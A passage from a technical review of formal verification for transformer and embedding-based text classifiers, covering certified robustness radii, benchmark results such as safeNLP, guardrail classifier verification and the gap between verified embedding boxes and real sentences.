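Liao and colleagues trained five of these transformers and five plain feed-forward networks of similar size, and checked each on 20 inputs. All 100 checks on the feed-forward networks proved robustness to changes of up to 0.01 in ℓ1 distance, but only 69 of the 100 on the transformers did. In the other 31, the average radius was 0.0041. Because the method is exact, this difference reflects real fragility in the transformers rather than a loose relaxation. It may be specific to this task, though, and is little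 evidence about large language models.

### Tighter planes and deeper networks

Two recent studies kept the 2020 approach but tuned the planes that enclose each product. Huang and colleagues used one- to three-layer networks of the same size as in 2020, and tested 60 combinations of sentence and position for Yelp and 50 for SST. With fixed planes, the average ℓ2 radius on Yelp was 0.307 for one layer, 0.211 for two and 0.130 for three, a slower decline than in the 2020 networks. Their best method raised these figures to 0.323, 0.221 and 0.142. The gains ranged from 0.5% on the one-layer SST network to about 9% at three layers. Verifying one three-layer case at a fixed radius took up to 100 seconds with tuned planes and up to 21 seconds with fixed planes.

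Liu and colleagues tested their method, BuFFeT, on deeper networks. They trained networks of one, two, three and six layers on both datasets, with eight heads and a width of 512, again without the division in the normalisation. They also tested TinyBERT, a compact model distilled from BERT, with four layers, 12 heads and token vectors of 312 entries. Each of the ten models had 140 tasks, each of which was to find the largest certified ℓ1 radius for a change to one word.

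BuFFeT has two versions. The faster one computes the range of the difference between the two planes and picks one of them by a fixed rule. The slower one searches for the blend of planes for every product that maximizes the lower bound on the classification margin, and stops as soon as that bound is positive.

On one-layer transformers, neither version improved much on the 2020 method. On six-layer transformers, the rule certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the 2020 method's, and the search up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the improvement reached about 2.7 times. The search did worse than the 2020 method in one of the 1,400 tasks, and the rule did worse more often.

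These are the best individual cases, and another measurement in the same paper found a much smaller improvement. With the radius held fixed on the three-layer SST network, the search improved the lower bound on the margin by an average of 0.46%. A better softmax relaxation that Wei and colleagues published in 2023 improved it by 1.18%, and combining the two improved it by 1.61%. The radius and margin results are compatible, since the radius comparison covers deeper networks and the 3.6 is a maximum, but a typical gain may be far smaller than that maximum.

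The search is also slow. On the six-layer SST network it took an average of 974 seconds per task, about 16 minutes, compared with 11 seconds for the 2020 method and 13 for the rule. "Are you a robot?" has five tokens that a user could change, so certifying a radius for each would take about 80 minutes at that speed. A developer could do this once for a few important questions, but it would take too long to do for thousands of messages after every update to the filter.

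### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB, their extension of branch and bound to general nonlinear operations, on four such networks for 32 × 32 images. The networks had one or two layers with three or six heads each. Every colour value could change by up to 1/255, so every token could vary slightly at the input.

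The team first removed every image on which an attack succeeded or that basic CROWN could verify. The table shows how many of the remaining images each method verified, with branch and bound limited to 300 seconds.

| Network | Images left | DeepT | Optimised slopes only | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 34 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 28 |
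| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 24 |

Branch and bound verified 101 of the 300 images, compared with 22 for optimised slopes alone. Splitting therefore helps on transformers even though their operations remain nonlinear after a split. The choice of what to split mattered less, since an older selection rule adapted from ReLU networks still verified 87. Because the images were filtered, these results do not show what fraction of all images the networks classify robustly.

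The vision transformers in the annual competition are similar, with two or three layers and the same limit of 1/255. α,β-CROWN leaves more than a third of these instances undecided.

### Weak verifier or fragile model

For each of the 199 images that GenBaB left undecided, either the attack missed a counterexample or the network is robust but the verifier is too weak to prove it. An exact method would determine which, but none can handle these networks.

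In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) construct networks and input regions whose robustness is already proven mathematically. If a verifier fails on one of these instances, the fault must lie with the verifier.

One of their constructions is a softmax attention module followed by a small classifier. They choose the weights so that each token's highest attention score stays the highest throughout the region, and they calculate how far the attention output can move. This bounds the change in each class score. If no score can change by more than 0.3, for example, the margin between two classes can shrink by at most 0.6, so a prediction with an initial margin of 1 cannot change. A second construction uses linear attention, which replaces the exponentials with simpler non-negative weights. One token always receives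 at least ρ times as much weight as all the others together, so with ρ = 9 it gets at least 90% of the attention.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved all 17 softmax instances and all 18 linear ones. PyRAT proved the 17 softmax instances in an average of 6 seconds, while the other two needed more than two minutes. PyRAT did not support the linear module, and two other tools supported neither, so their scores of zero reflect missing features and not loose bounds.

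The same tools failed on some of the constructed ReLU networks. One family contains pairs of ReLUs arranged so that at least one of each pair is always active, a constraint that a verifier loses when it relaxes the two separately. All 14 instances in this family are robust, so any instance left unproved is a failure of the tool. α,β-CROWN proved 13 of them, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

The attention results show that some verifiers can easily handle a softmax when the margin is large, but not how they would perform on a trained transformer. The construction needs a margin large enough for a fairly crude mathematical argument to succeed, which favours verifiers that also use crude bounds. It also covers only one attention module, so errors can't grow over several layers.

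Test problems with known answers can also expose unsound tools. When Troxell and colleagues set the perturbation to 99.9% of a small ReLU network's exact radius, several verifiers wrongly reported counterexamples, largely because of their numerical tolerances. A separate test on networks known not to be robust uncovered a bug that had made one popular verifier report false proofs. The verifier's developers have since fixed the bug.

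For trained text classifiers, the evidence that certified radii reflect something about the model is weaker. Shi and colleagues (2020) used the radii of a one-layer network to rank the words in 100 SST sentences, assuming that a smaller radius means a more important word. SST includes human ratings of each word's sentiment. The words ranked least important were on average only 0.01 from the neutral rating, compared with 0.40 for those ranked least important by a gradient-based method. Loose bounds can therefore still rank words sensibly in a shallow network, even if they understate how much each word can safely be perturbed.

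### Whether the region contains a synonym

A certified radius covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within that distance of the original word's vector. None of the three studies of one-word changes measured whether synonyms lie that close. As a rough comparison based on the 2020 figures, a synonym in the three-layer Yelp network would be covered only if it were at most about one-fifteenth as far from the original word as the nearest word that flips the prediction. In the one-layer SST network, it could be about two-thirds as far. Liu and colleagues concede that the region within a certified radius may contain few meaningful words, and that applying their method directly to text may therefore have limited practical value.

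When only one word can change, a simpler way to get a proof is to run the classifier with every word in the vocabulary in that position, as Shi and colleagues did to find the nearest word that flips the prediction. With 30,000 words and 1,000 runs per second, this takes half a minute for each position. It gives an exact answer for every one-word replacement, including synonyms far outside any certified radius. The only additional inputs the verifier's proof covers are vectors that correspond to no word.

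Enumeration becomes impractical when several words change at once. Changing two words allows 900 million combinations, which would take more than ten days to check. Verification is therefore most useful when many words change, but that is also when certified radii are smallest. Huang and colleagues left out tests with more than three varying words because the radii would have been too small for a useful comparison. Their method handles variation at every position from the second layer onwards, but all of that variation comes from one word vector, so the region is much smaller than if every word could change.

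Bonaert and colleagues also drew regions around the synonyms of each word in a sentence, instead of a ball around one word, and used DeepT to prove robustness to replacing many words at once. Such a proof covers real sentences by design if the list of synonyms is good.

### What made these proofs possible

Nearly all of these results depend on changes to the model, a narrow input region or both.

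| Study | Network | What varies | Changes that help the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2020 | 1–3 layers, width 256 | one or two words | ReLU, no division in the normalisation |
| Liao and colleagues | 1 layer, width 14 | the last of ten time steps | sparsemax, ReLU, no division in the normalisation |
| Huang and colleagues | 1–3 layers, width 256 | mainly one word | same set-up as in 2020 |
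| Liu and colleagues | 1–6 layers, width 512 | one word | ReLU, no division in the normalisation |
| Liu and colleagues, TinyBERT | 4 layers, width 312 | one word | ReLU |
| Shi and colleagues, GenBaB | 1–2 layers, 3 or 6 heads | every colour value, by up to 1/255 | ReLU, adversarial training |

Simplifying the normalisation and replacing the softmax reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests. Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered by an attack, usually reduces accuracy somewhat. All three are options when training a new filter but not when verifying an existing BERT.

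The first premise of the scale argument, that the encoder is far larger than anything verifiers handle, is therefore too broad. Verifiers can handle whole transformers, though still small ones, and the three-layer limit mentioned in the 2023 *ANTONIO* paper is out of date. The matrices in the six-layer BuFFeT network contain about 9 million weights and those in TinyBERT's layers about 4.6 million, compared with 85 million in BERT-base's layers. Shi and colleagues left BERT out of their 2020 tests because they did not expect tight bounds, and six years later Huang and colleagues gave a similar reason, along with limited GPU resources. The premise still holds in practice for an unmodified BERT-base, mainly because over twelve layers the bounds become too loose to prove anything useful about a region large enough to contain other words.

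## Verifying only the classifier on top of a frozen encoder

A developer who wants to keep an unmodified pretrained encoder can leave it out of the proof. The verifier then receives only the head N and a region S of possible sentence vectors, and tries to prove that

v ∈ S implies N(v) = "asks about identity".

If the proof succeeds, the filter correctly classifies every message whose vector lies in S. One can check whether a particular message is covered by running the encoder on it and comparing the resulting vector with the limits of S. Running the head on that vector would give the class just as quickly, so the proof is useful only for messages that nobody has tried. The next section covers whether S contains any such messages.

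### From a sentence to a box

Casadio and colleagues wrote ANTONIO, a Python library, to prepare such regions. It starts from a known question and generates variants that should keep its meaning. It can insert, delete, replace, swap or repeat a letter inside a word, which turns "Are you a robot?" into "Are you a robt?" or "Are you a ronot?". It can also delete or repeat a word, reorder neighbouring words, change a verb's tense, number or polarity, or rewrite whole sentences with a language model.

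An encoder then turns the question and each variant into a vector. ANTONIO uses Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The model in the library produces a vector of 384 numbers for each sentence.

The verifier needs a region that encloses these vectors. The smallest convex region is their convex hull, but computing it is infeasible in so many dimensions. ANTONIO instead uses a box bounded by the smallest and largest value of each coordinate.

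A box contains a lot of empty space when the points inside it lie along a diagonal. The box around (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) is a 2 × 2 square that extends to (0, 2) and (2, 0). If the axes turn by 45 degrees, all three points lie on one axis and the box shrinks to a line segment. ANTONIO therefore rotates the space before drawing the boxes, so that the axes follow the directions in which the sentence vectors vary most. It can then drop the directions in which they vary least, which speeds up training and verification. If the head takes only 30 of the 384 directions as input, the other 354 can't affect its output, so a proof about a 30-dimensional box holds for every sentence vector that projects into the box.

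Even a tight box can contain the vector of a sentence from the other class. Any head that classifies that sentence correctly then violates the specification. ANTONIO can shrink a box until it excludes such sentences, or replace one large box with several smaller ones around clusters.

The next step is to train the head against attacks inside the boxes. Each attack starts from a sentence's vector, and if a coordinate leaves the box, the attack moves it back to the nearest limit. Training on the resulting points reduces the head's errors inside the box. Ordinary adversarial training instead limits attacks to a cube of fixed size around each vector, regardless of where the variants lie.

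Finally, ANTONIO writes the head and the boxes in the file formats of the annual competition, so that any participating verifier can check them.

### Two verifiers on the same heads

Casadio and colleagues tested the pipeline on the R-U-A-Robot questions with Marabou, which is complete and SMT-based, and ERAN, which relies on relaxations. The table gives the percentage of regions that each tool verified. The cubes extend 0.05 either way from a sentence's vector along each dimension.

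| Verifier | How the head was trained | Cubes | Character-variant boxes | Word-variant boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | without attacks | 1.79 | 4.88 | 11.69 |
| Marabou | attacks in cubes | 18.46 | 21.99 | 41.93 |
| Marabou | attacks in character boxes | 7.37 | 30.41 | 41.93 |
| Marabou | attacks in word boxes | 12.17 | 25.82 | 45.12 |
| ERAN | without attacks | 0.00 | 0.87 | 1.80 |
| ERAN | attacks in cubes | 0.12 | 4.18 | 10.16 |
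| ERAN | attacks in character boxes | 0.00 | 4.43 | 8.97 |
| ERAN | attacks in word boxes | 0.04 | 4.05 | 10.75 |

A two-layer head trained on these questions classifies about 93% of sentences correctly. Yet for the head trained without attacks, Marabou verified fewer than 12% of the regions of each type. Training against attacks raised the share for word boxes to 45%. For each type of region, both verifiers did best on the head trained with attacks in that type.

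Both verifiers received the same heads and regions, so the differences in their results come from the verification method. For every head, Marabou proved at least four times as many word boxes as ERAN. Since Marabou is complete, any box it failed to prove either contains a counterexample or took too long, but the results do not separate the two cases.

Casadio and colleagues asked in 2024 why training against attacks helps. If the extra examples improved the head in general, adding the variants to the training data would work as well. Attacks inside cubes would also work as well if any kind of attack were enough. They found that attacks inside boxes drawn around real variants generally worked best, and that more sophisticated variants produced heads that were easier to verify. In the 2023 figures, the advantage over cubes is sometimes small, for example 45% against 42% on word boxes.

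### The safeNLP benchmark

Casadio and three colleagues used ANTONIO to build the competition's safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe. It has two heads, one trained on the R-U-A-Robot questions and the other on medical questions to chatbots. Each box surrounds the variants of one sentence, including rewrites by the language model Vicuna. The property to verify is that the head assigns the correct class to every point in the box.

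Both heads take 30 numbers as input, pass them through a hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and return two scores. Each has 4,226 parameters, including biases. The benchmark consists of 1,080 randomly selected specifications with a limit of 20 seconds each, or six hours in total.

The table shows how many of them the main tools proved and refuted. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen and colleagues and use the scoring without a tolerance.

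| Tool | Proved, 2025 | Refuted, 2025 | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 | Wrong verdicts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 433 | 647 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 331 | 647 | 387 | 660 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 425 | 645 | 390 | 573 | 86 |
| CORA | 338 | 644 | 258 | 639 | 0 |
| nnenum | 340 | 636 | 262 | 579 | 54 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 161 | 662 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled every instance in both years. Neither Marabou nor ERAN took part, so these results do not allow a direct comparison with them.

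In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 39% of the specifications and found counterexamples to the other 61%. The heads therefore misclassify at least one point in most of the boxes, even after training against attacks inside them. Because every instance already has an answer, only better training or different boxes could raise the 39%, not a better verifier.

A counterexample here is a vector that may not correspond to any sentence. Finding one is therefore weaker evidence against the filter than it seems, since the filter may still be right about every real message in the box.

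SuperSimple, which never splits cases, found all 662 counterexamples with its attack but proved only 161 of the 418 true properties. More than half of the proofs therefore needed something stronger than linear bounds with optimised slopes, even though these heads have a single layer of 128 ReLUs. The gap between ERAN and Marabou probably has a similar cause.

Verifiers can give wrong verdicts even on small networks. NeuralSAT made no errors on this benchmark in 2025 but gave 86 wrong verdicts in 2026, and nnenum gave 54. Anyone who relies on a proof about a filter should confirm it with a second tool or an independent proof checker.

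### How much of the filter the proof covers

The encoder behind safeNLP is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a compact Sentence-BERT model with six layers and about 22.7 million parameters. The verifier examines only the head, which has about 0.02% of the filter's parameters.

This encoder is about a fifth of the size of BERT-base, the example in the original scale argument. The matrices in its layers contain about 10.6 million weights, not many more than the 9 million in the six-layer text classifier that Liu and colleagues verified from end to end. The comparison with BERT-base therefore overstates how far this encoder is from the transformers that verifiers have handled. Liu and colleagues' method might still not work here, because this encoder has GELUs and standard normalisation, and their classifier had neither.

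Leaving out the encoder also lets one region cover sentences of different lengths. "Are you a robot?" and "Are you really a robot?" have different numbers of tokens, so no region around a fixed number of token vectors can contain both. But a sentence vector always has 384 entries, so one box can enclose insertions, deletions and complete rewrites, which the one-word regions of the previous section cannot.

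A developer could use a larger head than the ones in safeNLP, since verifiers can handle VGG-16, which has about 30,000 times as many parameters. The developer could also count the encoder's last layer as part of the head, but verifying that layer would mean drawing regions around token vectors again, which would bring back the problems of attention and varying length.

### A head with no hidden layer

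The head can also be so simple that it needs no verifier at all. In 2026, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, studied guardrail classifiers, which screen the messages sent to or from a language model for harmful content. Their heads multiply each entry of the sentence vector x by a weight, add a bias b, and apply the sigmoid function σ, which turns any score z into a number between 0 and 1:

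f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The classifier flags a message as harmful when f(x) exceeds a threshold τ, so verifying a box means showing that f(x) is above τ everywhere in it. The sigmoid increases with the score, so f is smallest where the score is smallest. The score is a sum with one term for each coordinate, and within the box each coordinate can vary independently between its limits. The minimum is therefore at a corner where every coordinate with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every coordinate with a negative weight is at its upper limit.

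Take weights (2, −1), a bias of 0.5, and a box in which x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The worst corner is (0.5, 1), with a score of

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

The sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62, which proves that the classifier flags the whole box when the threshold is 0.5. If the threshold is 0.7, the corner is a counterexample, although the centre of the box, (1, 0), has an output of 0.92.

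Verifying a linear classifier over a box of encoder outputs requires only the last step of linear bound propagation. There are no nonlinear units to relax between the box and the score, so the bound is exact and every box gets either a proof or a counterexample. The calculation takes about one multiplication per coordinate.

### Every set of boxes failed

Kezins and colleagues built three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained each encoder together with its head on AEGIS 2.0, an AI safety dataset, and then kept both fixed. The verification treats these encoders the same as ones that were frozen during training.

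To define harmful regions, they ran 10,000 harmful prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech, through each classifier and collected the input vectors to its head. They drew one box around all the vectors, after a rotation like ANTONIO's. They also grouped the vectors into dense clusters and drew a box around each cluster.

They tested two thresholds. The "optimal" one best balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms, and the "pessimistic" one is low enough to catch all 100 harmful prompts in their test set.

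| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Harmful test prompts caught at the optimal threshold | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Lowest output among the 10,000 harmful prompts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| One box | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| Several boxes | refuted | refuted | refuted |

The refutations hold at both thresholds. For the clusters, Kezins and colleagues report one verdict for each set of boxes, so at least one box in each set contained a counterexample, but they do not say how many did.

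The single box was certain to fail verification because it encloses all 10,000 prompts, and each classifier gave at least one of them an output below both thresholds. That prompt's vector is a counterexample, and running the classifier on the prompts would find it without a verifier. Failure was not certain for the clusters, because a misclassified prompt may belong to no cluster. A more informative test would draw the boxes only around prompts that the classifier catches, so that any counterexample would be new.

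Even then, a proof would be difficult to obtain in so many dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 entries. If each entry can raise or lower the score by up to 0.01 within the box, the worst corner scores 40.96 below the centre. If the entries of real prompts varied independently by about that much, most of the changes would cancel, and the prompts' scores would typically differ from the centre's by only about 0.64, which is 64 times less. The worst-case score is exact for the box, but the box contains combinations of values far more extreme than any real prompt is likely to produce.

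The boxes also leave out many harmful prompts. When Kezins and colleagues drew a single box around 9,900 of the prompts and tested it on the other 100, the box for Llama contained only 23% of them, compared with 83% for GPT-2. Using several boxes raised Llama's share to at most 28% and let in more harmless prompts. Any proof about Llama's boxes would therefore not have covered most new harmful prompts.

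Kezins and colleagues attribute the low figure to the way Llama spreads harmful prompts across its vector space, but the number of dimensions may explain much of it. If prompts are random draws from the same source, a new one has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the previous 9,900 in any given direction. With 4,096 independent directions, it would fall within every range only 44% of the time. With 768, the number in the smallest version of GPT-2, it would do so 86% of the time, close to the 83% observed. The rotation could explain some of Llama's remaining shortfall, since fitting the axes to the 9,900 prompts makes the box tighter around those prompts than around new ones.

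### Probabilities from a fitted distribution

Kezins and colleagues also used a method that does not depend on boxes. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a combination of bell-shaped distributions, to the harmful vectors and calculated the probability that the classifier would flag a vector drawn from it.

This probability is easy to compute for a linear head, because a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. For one component with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the score has mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The sigmoid output exceeds τ when the score exceeds ln(τ/(1 − τ)), and the standard normal distribution gives the probability that it does. With several components, the total probability is the weighted average of their probabilities.

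In the two-dimensional example, suppose harmful vectors have mean (1, 0) and vary independently in each direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score then has mean 2.5 and variance 4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.25. A threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a score of 0.85, so the classifier flags about 93% of the distribution. The worst-corner calculation refuted the box at the same threshold. The two results are consistent because verifying the box requires the classifier to flag every point in it, including unlikely corners that have little effect on the probability.

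The table shows the share of the fitted distribution that each classifier would flag.

| | Optimal threshold | Pessimistic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% |

These percentages describe the fitted distribution, and they apply to real prompts only as far as the fit is good. BERT's 100% does not prove that it catches everything, since one of the 10,000 prompts had an output of 0.070, below the pessimistic threshold of 0.13. The percentages also differ from the test results. At the optimal threshold, Llama caught all 100 harmful test prompts and BERT caught 86%, but the calculated percentages are 80% and 55%.

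The fit is especially doubtful for Llama. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million distinct values, too many to estimate reliably from 10,000 prompts. Kezins and colleagues therefore used a version that ignores correlations between entries within each component, and they acknowledge that it may underestimate how spread out the harmful prompts are.

BERT's jump from 55% to 100% has a simpler explanation. Its fit uses a single Gaussian, so the two percentages imply that harmful prompts' scores have a mean almost exactly at the optimal threshold and a standard deviation below about 0.75. Many harmful prompts therefore score just below the threshold, and lowering it catches nearly all of them.

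### Why the encoder's size drops out

Llama-3.1-8B has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base, but the same one-line formula verifies its head, with 4,096 terms in the sum instead of 768. The encoder runs once on each prompt to produce the vectors for the boxes, and this ordinary forward pass requires no bounds. The whole study, including training, took about four GPU hours.

The method does not involve analysing the encoder, so it would work equally well with one of a trillion parameters. Llama affects the verdict only through the head's weights and the 10,000 vectors that define the boxes. A different encoder that produced the same vectors for those prompts would lead to the same verdict with the same head, regardless of its outputs for other prompts.

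## What a proof about embedding vectors says about sentences

The scale argument's third premise is that the head is worth verifying by itself. A successful proof shows that the head N classifies every vector in a box S correctly, but the chatbot's operator wants a guarantee about messages. If P is the set of all messages that ask whether the user is talking to a machine, that guarantee is

s ∈ P implies N(E(s)) = "asks about identity".

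To get from the proof to the guarantee, one needs another premise:

s ∈ P implies E(s) ∈ S.

The encoder has to place every phrasing of the question inside the verified box, or inside one of the verified boxes if there are several.

### The missing premise

The proof does not support this premise, because its result would be the same for any encoder that returns the same vectors for the sentences used to draw the box. One such encoder could send every other message to a vector that the head classifies as "does not ask", and the filter would then miss every new phrasing of the question. Real encoders do tend to place similar sentences close together, but the evidence for that comes from testing them.

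An ordinary typo can move a sentence's vector outside the box. For example, suppose that sentence vectors have two entries and that the head flags a message when x₁ − 0.4 is positive.

| Message | Vector | Score | Used to draw the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.10 | yes |
| Are you a robt? | (0.46, 0.23) | 0.06 | yes |
| Are you a ronot? | (0.44, 0.18) | 0.04 | yes |
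| Arre you a robot? | (0.49, 0.25) | 0.09 | yes |
| Are you a rboot? | (0.31, 0.22) | −0.09 | no |

In the box, x₁ lies between 0.44 and 0.50, so the score is at least 0.04 and the proof succeeds. The encoder splits "rboot" into different tokens and places the message nearer to questions about restarting a computer. The filter misses the message, but the proof is still correct because it covers only vectors in the box. If the vector had been (0.42, 0.22), which is also outside the box, the filter would have flagged the message, but the proof would not have guaranteed it.

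Real encoders also place some sentences with typos far from the originals. In their 2024 study, Casadio and colleagues generated 14,450 variants of robot questions by altering one character in each. With the compact Sentence-BERT encoder, 12% of the variants had a cosine similarity below 0.6 to the original question. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.6 means a distance of about 0.89. The corners of a 30-dimensional cube that extends 0.05 either way along each dimension are only 0.27 from its centre. Dropping most of the 384 directions shortens the distances between sentences, so some of these variants may end up closer than 0.89.

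Some certificates include such a premise explicitly. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the plane spanned by the embeddings of two descriptions, such as "day" and "night". An embedding stays in that plane if it varies only in how strongly it matches those two descriptions. Whether a real change to a photograph moves its embedding this way is a separate question about the encoder.

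### The embedding gap

The embedding gap is the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it is meant to represent. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a general problem. A program has to handle objects in the world, but an embedding function turns them into vectors, and a specification for the network can refer only to the vectors.

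The network in ACAS Xu, the aircraft system from the early verification work, reads five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, so a box of inputs corresponds directly to a range of flight situations. A box of embedding vectors doesn't correspond to a range of sentences in this way, because most of its vectors belong to no sentence, and a person can't easily tell which sentences it does contain.

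A verified region can therefore fail by containing hardly any sentences beyond those used to define it, or by containing sentences with a different meaning.

Casadio and colleagues give an example of a rephrasing that changes a sentence's meaning. The language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the verified box contains the new sentence's vector, the proof guarantees that the head will wrongly flag it as an identity question.

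### Small regions verify but contain few sentences

Casadio and colleagues introduced a metric called generalisability to measure how many sentences a set of regions contains. They compute it without a verifier by generating new variants of known sentences, encoding them, and calculating the percentage whose vectors fall inside at least one region.

They compared several kinds of region, using 144,500 variants of the robot questions and 11,209 variants of questions from a medical dataset. The table shows the share of regions that ERAN proved for a head trained without attacks, and the share of variants that the regions contained. To build the boxes around variants, they used word edits of the robot questions and rewrites of the medical questions by Polyjuice, a sentence-rewriting model.

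| Regions | Robot, proved | Robot, variants inside | Medical, proved | Medical, variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, 0.005 either way | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, 0.05 either way | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One large box | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes have by far the best verification results, but they are almost useless because they contain so few variants. Around the medical questions, 989 of these cubes contained just 10 of the 11,209 variants. In the 2023 *ANTONIO* paper, Casadio and colleagues had already warned that proofs about such small regions give no more assurance than measuring accuracy. Cubes ten times as wide contain many more variants, but ERAN can verify almost none of these cubes, so there is a trade-off between verifiability and generalisability.

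Boxes drawn around real variants ease the trade-off. For the robot questions, the boxes have about the same average volume as the wider cubes but contain 48% of the variants instead of 38%, and ERAN proves slightly more of the boxes. For the medical questions, the boxes contain almost the same share of variants as the wider cubes, but ERAN proves ten times as many boxes as cubes. Marabou gives the same ranking on both datasets, and for the medical questions it proved 62% of the boxes and 38% of the wider cubes.

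A region's volume alone is a poor guide to how many sentences it contains. The large box around the robot questions has more than 10¹⁹ times the average volume of a word-variant box, but it contains only three percentage points more of the variants than all the word-variant boxes combined. The word-variant boxes together fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the box that encloses all the sentences in the dataset.

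Training the head against attacks inside the boxes also raised the share Marabou proved on the medical questions, from 62% to 82%, and α,β-CROWN proved 88% for the same head. When the variants were simply added to the training data instead, Marabou's share fell to 38%. Neither kind of training changes which sentences the boxes contain, because the encoder and the boxes stay the same.

### How much the verified boxes cover

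The 48% figure overstates the guarantee because it counts variants inside all of the boxes, including boxes that no verifier proved. The test is also easy, because every variant comes from a question in the dataset and six of its eleven kinds of edit are the ones used to draw the boxes.

In a later experiment in the same study, Casadio and colleagues drew boxes around a mixture of character edits, word edits and Vicuna rewrites, and counted only the variants inside verified boxes. With the best head for each dataset, Marabou verified 21.9% of the boxes for robot questions and 73.5% of those for medical questions. The verified boxes contained 21.7% of the 44,013 robot variants and 70.6% of the 15,530 medical variants.

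The test variants appear to be the same sentences used to draw the boxes, since their numbers match exactly. Each variant used to draw a box lies in that box by construction. If Marabou verifies 70% of the boxes, those boxes will therefore contain roughly 70% of the variants, however the encoder handles new sentences. This would explain why the two pairs of percentages are close, and it means the experiment provides little evidence about paraphrases that nobody used to build a box.

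The choice of encoder also made a large difference. With two GPT-based encoders of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, Marabou proved at most 12% of the robot boxes and 25% of the medical ones. These encoders produced boxes far larger in volume than those from the 22-million-parameter Sentence-BERT model. A larger encoder adds no computation to verifying the head, but how it spreads out the variants can determine whether the proof succeeds.

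### Sentences with a different meaning

Casadio and colleagues measure the opposite failure with embedding error, the percentage of boxes that are verified for one class but contain at least one sentence from another. They generated 40,270 variants of messages that do not ask about identity and checked whether any fell inside a verified box. In the worst case, 101 did, across 3 of the 3,400 boxes (0.09%). One was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?". None of the 12,709 variants of non-medical questions fell inside a verified medical box.

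These figures are low partly because the metric counts only variants of sentences from the other class. It omits variants of identity questions that are no longer identity questions, as in the Vicuna example, because the dataset still labels them as such. Two people checked 50 Vicuna rewrites from the robot dataset. One judged the label wrong for 20% of them, the other for 24%. For the simpler character and word edits, the figures were only 1% and 5%. The two often disagreed about which sentences had changed class, so these percentages are rough. If a fifth of all rewrites change class and a box encloses five independent rewrites, about two-thirds of the boxes contain at least one sentence with the wrong meaning.

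Removing variants with a cosine similarity below 0.6 discarded a third of the Vicuna rewrites of robot questions and slightly increased the share of boxes that Marabou could prove. But similarity between vectors is a weak test of meaning. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) compared the vectors of sentences with those of simple statements, and the typical cosine similarity was between 0.68 and 0.71 whether or not the sentence contained the statement.

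Larger regions can mix the classes much more. In the guardrail study by Kezins and colleagues, the single box around GPT-2's representations of harmful prompts also contained roughly half of the harmless test prompts. A classifier that passed verification on that box would have to block all of those harmless prompts too.

The harm from such errors depends on the class. A stray sentence in a box verified as "asks about identity" causes a minor, unnecessary disclosure, whereas a dangerous message in a box verified as "safe to answer" is certain to get through. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class that the filter has to catch.

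### Why a counterexample is rarely a sentence

When a verifier refutes a box, it returns a vector that the head misclassifies. Usually no message produces that vector, so a developer has no text to read. The box contains infinitely many vectors, and an encoder that accepts messages up to some maximum length can produce only finitely many of them. The verifier picks its counterexample without checking whether the encoder can produce it.

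Kezins and colleagues attribute the problem to compression, arguing that a single vector cannot be expanded back into a whole prompt. Results on language models suggest a different explanation. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same internal vector in GPT-type models. An algorithm can recover a prompt from the vectors that prompt produced, so vectors from real prompts still contain the prompt's information.

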